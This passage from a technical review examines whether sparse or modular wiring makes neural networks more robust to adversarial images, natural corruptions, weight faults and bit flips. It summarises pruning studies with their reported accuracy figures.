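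The modular network also had information that the monolithic ones lacked, because the researchers chose its modules to match the corruptions present. A deployed system would have to detect the corruptions itself, and would insert the wrong module if it misidentified them. A fairer comparison would give the monolithic networks the same information as an extra input. Without that control, the experiment shows that separate corrections can combine well when someone selects the right ones, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from modularity.

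Mason and colleagues also tried using a separate network for each corruption to correct the image itself before classifying it. This worked relatively poorly on images with two or three corruptions but often beat all the other methods on images with more. These networks are modular too, so the best place to put the modules seems to depend on how many corruptions the image has.

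## Does sparse connectivity by itself protect a network?

Modular networks have few connections between modules, so some of the robustness that researchers attribute to modularity might come simply from having fewer connections. The question also matters to engineers, who often remove most of a network's connections to save memory and energy.

### Equally sparse, differently wired

Eight units with three connections each have 12 of the 28 possible connections. They can be wired like the corners of a cube, with a connection along each edge. The best division into two groups separates opposite faces, leaving eight connections inside the groups and four between them. Q is then 8/12 − 0.5, or about 0.17. A cube has three pairs of opposite faces, so three divisions are equally good.

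Another way is to take the two groups of four from the eight-unit network at the start and remove the connection between them. Q is then 0.5, the maximum for two modules. Each unit is connected to every other unit in its module, but the network as a whole is exactly as sparse as the cube.

A disturbance in one corner of the cube can reach every other unit within three steps, while in the network with two groups it cannot leave its group. The argument that modules contain damage therefore doesn't extend to sparse networks in general, even though pruning often lowers a network's n-cut.

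### Pruning and sparse training

Pruning removes connections from a dense network. Usually, an engineer trains the network, removes the weights closest to zero by setting them to zero, and then trains the remaining weights a little more to recover the lost accuracy. The engineer can do this in one step or in rounds. For example, removing a third of the remaining weights in each of six rounds leaves about 9% of the original weights, a sparsity of 91%. Structured pruning removes whole filters or channels instead of single weights, which gives a larger speedup on ordinary hardware but usually lowers accuracy more.

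Sparse training starts with a sparse network, so it never needs a dense one. Static sparse training keeps the pattern of connections fixed, while dynamic sparse training regularly deletes the weakest connections during training and adds new ones, either at random or where the gradient is largest.

A pruned network can differ from a dense one in how many connections it has, which connections it has, and how long it trained. Any of these differences could affect its robustness.

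### The linear case

The effect of sparsity is easiest to calculate for a classifier with one layer, which adds up its weighted inputs and chooses a class by the sign of the total. Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most $e$. If $\delta_i$ is the change to input $i$, the total changes by

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i\delta_i\Big|\;\le\;\sum_i|w_i|\,|\delta_i|\;\le\;e\sum_i|w_i|$$

FGSM reaches this limit, so the largest possible shift is $e$ times the sum of the absolute weights.

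A dense classifier with 100 weights of 0.1 and a sparse one with 10 weights of 0.316 both have squared weights that add up to 1. With $e=0.03$, the attacker can shift the dense classifier's total by 0.03 × 10 = 0.30 and the sparse one's by 0.03 × 3.16 = 0.095, so the sparse classifier looks about three times as robust.

However, the sparse classifier also receives less signal. Suppose every input supports the correct answer with strength $s$. The dense classifier's margin, the distance of its total from zero, is 100 × 0.1 × $s$ = 10$s$, while the sparse one's is 3.16$s$. Sparsity reduces the margin and the attacker's shift by the same factor, so both classifiers fail when $e$ exceeds $s$.

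Sparsity does help if the other 90 inputs carry no signal. The dense classifier's margin is then only $s$, and it fails when $e$ exceeds 0.1$s$. The sparse classifier still tolerates changes up to $s$, ten times as large. In general, if input $i$ supports the correct answer with strength $s_i$, the largest change that a classifier tolerates is

$$e^*=\frac{\sum_i|w_i|\,s_i}{\sum_i|w_i|}$$

This is a weighted average of the signal strengths. Dropping an input raises the average only if that input is less informative than average.

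When all inputs are equally informative, the sparse classifier is about three times as vulnerable to random noise as the dense one, though no more vulnerable to the attacker. If each input has independent noise of typical size $\sigma$, the total has noise of typical size $\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. This is $\sigma$ for both classifiers, but the sparse one has less than a third of the dense one's margin.

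The square root also appears when the attacker can change any of the inputs but the Euclidean length of the total change is limited. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, derived both relationships for linear classifiers and tested them on handwritten 1s and 7s. Pruning made the classifiers more accurate when the attacker could change every pixel slightly. But it did not increase the average length of the change needed to fool them, and that length fell very slightly after the first round of pruning.

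### Early results in deeper networks

For networks with several layers, Guo and colleagues used an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant that multiplies the sizes of the layers' weights. They proved that deleting weights at random lowers the expected value of a bound of this kind. They held the surviving weights fixed in the proof, but training after pruning can make those weights larger. As in the linear case, a lower constant also helps only if the network's margin doesn't shrink as much.

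Their experiments covered two small networks for handwritten digits and two deeper ones for CIFAR-10. Moderate pruning made all four more robust to the single-step FGSM attack and to DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network. Robustness dropped sharply beyond some level of sparsity, sometimes before accuracy on unaltered images did.

Two heavily pruned digit networks from an earlier paper show the effect of going too far:

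| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | Average length of DeepFool's change |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, dense | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| Fully connected, 98.2% sparse | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| Convolutional, dense | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| Convolutional, 99.1% sparse | 67.9% | 1.74 |

The sparse fully connected network was more robust to one attack and less robust to the other. The sparse convolutional network was less robust to both.

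Guo and colleagues also used a penalty on activity to vary how many units were active. When the share of inactive units feeding the last layer of a fully connected network rose from 45% to 76%, accuracy under FGSM attack rose from 28.6% to 39.9%. With 95% inactive, it fell to 21.0%, although accuracy on unaltered images was still 98.0%.

These results are weak evidence by current standards because the networks had no adversarial training and the researchers did not test them with PGD.

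### Pruning with adversarial training

Later studies combined pruning with adversarial training. Wang, Liao and colleagues (*Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, 2020) concluded that sparse weights improve robustness, but their results depend on the dataset. They pruned adversarially trained networks by four methods, trained them adversarially again, and attacked them with 100-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, only 4 of 31 pruned networks were more robust than the dense network they came from, each by about half a percentage point or less. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, 14 of 19 pruned networks were more robust. The largest gain raised accuracy under attack from 14.4% to 17.3%, with 90% of the weights removed.

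The pruned networks had a second round of adversarial training, which could account for some of the gains. Giving the dense networks the same extra training would have shown how much it contributed.

*HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) improved the choice of which connections to keep. The method gives each connection an importance score and trains the scores on adversarial images while the weights stay fixed. It then keeps the connections with the highest scores and trains their weights further. The table shows accuracy for a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The attacks on ImageNet used a smaller $\epsilon$.

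| Connections removed | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, PGD | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.9% | 60.2% | 32.0% |
| 95% | 78.9% | 48.7% | 47.1% | 21.4% |
| 99% | 73.2% | 41.7% | 31.5% | 13.0% |

Robustness fell proportionally more than ordinary accuracy. At 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10, the network lost 20% of its accuracy under attack and 11% of its ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, the losses were 59% and 48%. In percentage points, however, the CIFAR-10 losses were almost equal (10.2 and 9.5), and on ImageNet ordinary accuracy fell more (28.7 points compared with 19.0).

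Sparsity didn't always reduce robustness. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, removing 90% of the connections from another network raised its accuracy under attack from 60.1% to 62.8%, but removing 99% lowered it to 52.4%.

Among equally sparse networks, the choice of connections mattered a great deal. At 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10, Sehwag and colleagues obtained 41.7% accuracy under attack with their own method, 34.1% by keeping the largest weights, and 24.6% by training a sparse network from scratch.

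In an even clearer case, researchers started with a network that had only ordinary training and 0% accuracy under attack. They searched for the half of its connections that gave the best results on adversarial images and deleted the rest, without changing the remaining weights. Accuracy under attack rose to 43.5%. Deleting connections can therefore make a network much more robust, but here the search took the place of adversarial training, and deleting a different half might not have helped.

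### Re-evaluation with stronger attacks

By 2024 researchers had proposed many ways to prune networks while keeping them robust, but their tests were hard to compare. Piras, Pintor and colleagues reviewed 26 methods in *Adversarial Pruning* (2024) and found that 17 had never been tested with AutoAttack, now the standard test. They then tested the available methods under identical conditions, using AutoAttack at $\epsilon=8/255$.

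For networks with similar sparsity, the new accuracies were 1.7 to 6.4 percentage points lower than the published ones, which were measured with PGD. One method's published accuracy was 49.3% at 90% sparsity, but its new accuracy was 42.9%. Differences in training or sparsity may explain some of the gap. A stronger attack would also lower the scores of dense networks, so the gap doesn't by itself prove that pruning is harmful. But the gap is larger than most of the gains that Wang and colleagues reported for pruning, so a pruned network's PGD score is weak evidence that it is more robust than a dense network tested with other attacks.

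Piras and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on the dense networks from which some methods start, which allows a fairer comparison. These are the accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Pruning method | Dense | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADMM | 44.4% | 43.7% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| HYDRA | 46.9% | 43.3% | 42.5% | 38.8% |
| HARP | 49.5% | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.5% |
| PwoA | 49.5% | 45.4% | 41.3% | 29.0% |

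Every pruned network in the table is less robust than its dense starting point. When the results for VGG-16 are included, a pruned network did better than the dense one in only 1 of 24 comparisons. On SVHN, pruned networks did better in 6 of 21, but never with 99% of the weights removed. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that sparsity protects against adversarial images, at least at sparsities of 90% or more. It does show that a careful pruning method can remove most of a network's connections with a modest loss of robustness.

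HARP held up best at 99% sparsity, probably because it chooses a separate sparsity for each layer. Piras and colleagues found that letting sparsity vary between layers also improved the simple method of removing the smallest weights, raising its accuracy under AutoAttack from 30.0% to 37.0% at 99% sparsity. The two networks had the same number of connections, so the gain came entirely from where the connections were.

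The ranking of methods also depended on the strength of the attack. Of three leading methods, HARP was the most robust against small changes, FlyingBird usually led near $\epsilon=8/255$, and HYDRA led against larger changes.

### Corrupted images

Sparse training has given small but fairly consistent gains on naturally corrupted images. In *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared sparse and dense training on images and videos with blur, noise, fog and other corruptions. In one test, a network with half its connections missing outperformed its dense counterpart on 18 of 19 types of corruption.

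The average gains were modest. In the paper's summary of nine comparisons, three versions of dynamic sparse training improved accuracy by between 0 and 1.1 percentage points on corrupted images and by between 1.4 and 2.7 on corrupted videos. The summary uses one chosen sparsity for each comparison, which may slightly overstate the benefit. Wu and colleagues also report gains of nearly 25% on the most severe noise, but these are relative to the dense network's accuracy, so a rise from 8% to 10% would count as a gain of 25%.

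To explain the gains, the researchers removed either the fine detail or the coarse structure from test images. Removing fine detail hurt the sparse networks less than the dense ones, while removing coarse structure hurt both about equally. The sparse networks apparently relied less on fine detail, which pixel noise disrupts most. This fits the linear case, where dropping connections helps if they carry little useful signal.

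Most of these networks were not very sparse. The ImageNet and video networks kept 90% of their connections, and the others in the summary kept 60%. Deleting and regrowing connections during training may have reduced overfitting, so the gains may not come from the final wiring. Comparing these networks with static sparse networks that have the same number of connections would help separate the two explanations. Wu and colleagues cite work by Timpl and colleagues in which static sparse networks also became more robust if they were made wider and deeper to keep their capacity. Wu and colleagues leave improvements at high sparsity to future work.

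### Spare connections as redundancy

Pruning can make a network more vulnerable to internal damage, because the connections it removes may be backups. In each block of the 40-unit example, ten units carried the same signal, so losing one removed only a tenth of it. Replacing their ten connections to the output with a single connection of weight 1 would give the same result, but losing that connection would remove the whole signal. If each connection fails independently with a probability of 10%, the expected squared error is 0.019 with ten connections and 0.1 with one.

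Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, looked for this effect in small convolutional networks that recognize handwritten digits. They trained the networks adversarially, pruned the smallest weights, and retrained. They then set randomly chosen remaining weights to zero, as a chip fault might, without further training. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over five runs on unattacked images.

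| Weights pruned | Accuracy with no faults | Accuracy with 40% of remaining weights lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 70.4% ± 31.1 |
| 20% | 98.4% | 80.9% ± 13.8 |
| 40% | 98.3% | 93.6% ± 1.4 |
| 60% | 98.4% | 89.1% ± 7.0 |
| 80% | 98.3% | 72.4% ± 17.0 |

Pruning did not clearly make the networks more fragile. The moderately pruned networks did best, but results varied so much across the five runs that this could be due to chance. After losing 80% of their remaining weights, all the networks performed close to random guessing.

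The comparison also favours the pruned networks because the same fault rate destroys fewer of their weights. For every 100 original weights, a 40% fault rate destroys 40 in the unpruned network but only 8 in the network pruned to 20. A fixed fault rate is the right comparison for a chip that stores only the remaining weights, if every memory cell is equally likely to fail. Destroying the same number of weights in each network would damage the pruned ones much more.

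Pruning and these faults both set weights to zero. Removing the smallest 80% of the weights and retraining reduced accuracy almost not at all, but zeroing a random 40% without retraining lowered the unpruned network's accuracy by 28 points on average. A network can thus have far more weights than necessary and still depend on many of them until it is retrained.

Adversarial training made the networks more sensitive to these faults. Accuracy began to fall at a lower fault rate than with ordinary training, and the difference became clear once more than 20% of the weights had failed.

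### Bit flips in pruned networks

A flipped bit can do more harm than a lost weight because it can make a tiny weight enormous. Computers often store a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, in which eight bits form an exponent that sets the scale. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.1 turns it into about $3.4\times10^{37}$. Even a near-zero weight that normally contributes little can therefore ruin the output if the wrong bit flips. Pruning the weight removes that danger if the computer no longer stores it.

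However, *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* (2024) found that a random bit flip was more likely to cause an error after pruning. Its explanation is that an unpruned network has many spare weights, so a flip usually hits one that matters little. But *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) points out that a pruned network uses less memory, so fewer random flips occur in it.

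The two effects can cancel exactly. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, and a flip would cause an error in 100 of them. A random flip then has a 10% chance of causing an error. Pruning 800 of the harmless weights raises that chance to 50%, but only a fifth as many flips occur, so the expected number of harmful flips stays the same. Pruning reduces this number only if it removes weights whose flips would cause errors, and increases it if the network comes to depend more on the weights that remain.

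In *From Arithmetic to Logic*, Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) tested small, fully connected networks by flipping each stored bit with the same probability. Extra units made these networks less robust. When one bit in 100,000 flipped, a digit-recognition network with 1,024 hidden units lost nearly 40% of its accuracy, while one with 64 hidden units remained robust.

The researchers attribute this to errors that add up when a unit has many inputs, but the difference in the number of weights may be enough to explain it. With 784 input pixels and ten outputs, the wide network has about 813,000 weights and the narrow one about 51,000. At that flip rate, the highest exponent bit flips in an average of about eight weights in the wide network and about 0.5 in the narrow one. Extra units can compensate for lost connections, but they help little if a single fault can overwhelm all the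 correct signals.

Bacellar and colleagues then compared dense and sparse networks that took up the same amount of storage. Networks with at least 90% of their connections missing withstood higher flip rates than dense ones. This is better evidence for sparsity itself, because equal storage means that the sparse networks were not simply smaller targets. If a unit has $k$ active inputs, and the errors in its weights have mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, its expected squared error grows roughly as

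$$k\,v+k^2\mu^2$$

Reducing $k$ from 100 to 10 makes the first term ten times smaller and the second a hundred times smaller. But the formula leaves out the signal, which also shrinks when a unit has fewer inputs. The formula therefore explains why a sparse unit has smaller errors but doesn't explain why the network as a whole stays accurate.

The study doesn't report whether the sparse networks were also more modular. A direct test would give every network the same units and the same number of connections, wire some in separate groups and others like the cube, and flip bits at the same rate in both kinds.

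Bacellar and colleagues studied extremely sparse networks made of lookup tables. Each unit typically reads no more than six bits and looks up its one-bit output in a table. With six inputs, the table has 64 entries, so one flipped entry affects only one of the 64 possible input patterns. These networks lost only about 2% of their accuracy when 10% of all stored bits flipped, and 8% when 20% did. Conventional networks did no better than chance at those rates. However, the lookup networks also store single bits instead of floating-point numbers, and their units can output only 0 or 1. Both features limit the damage from a flipped bit, so sparsity explains only part of the robustness.
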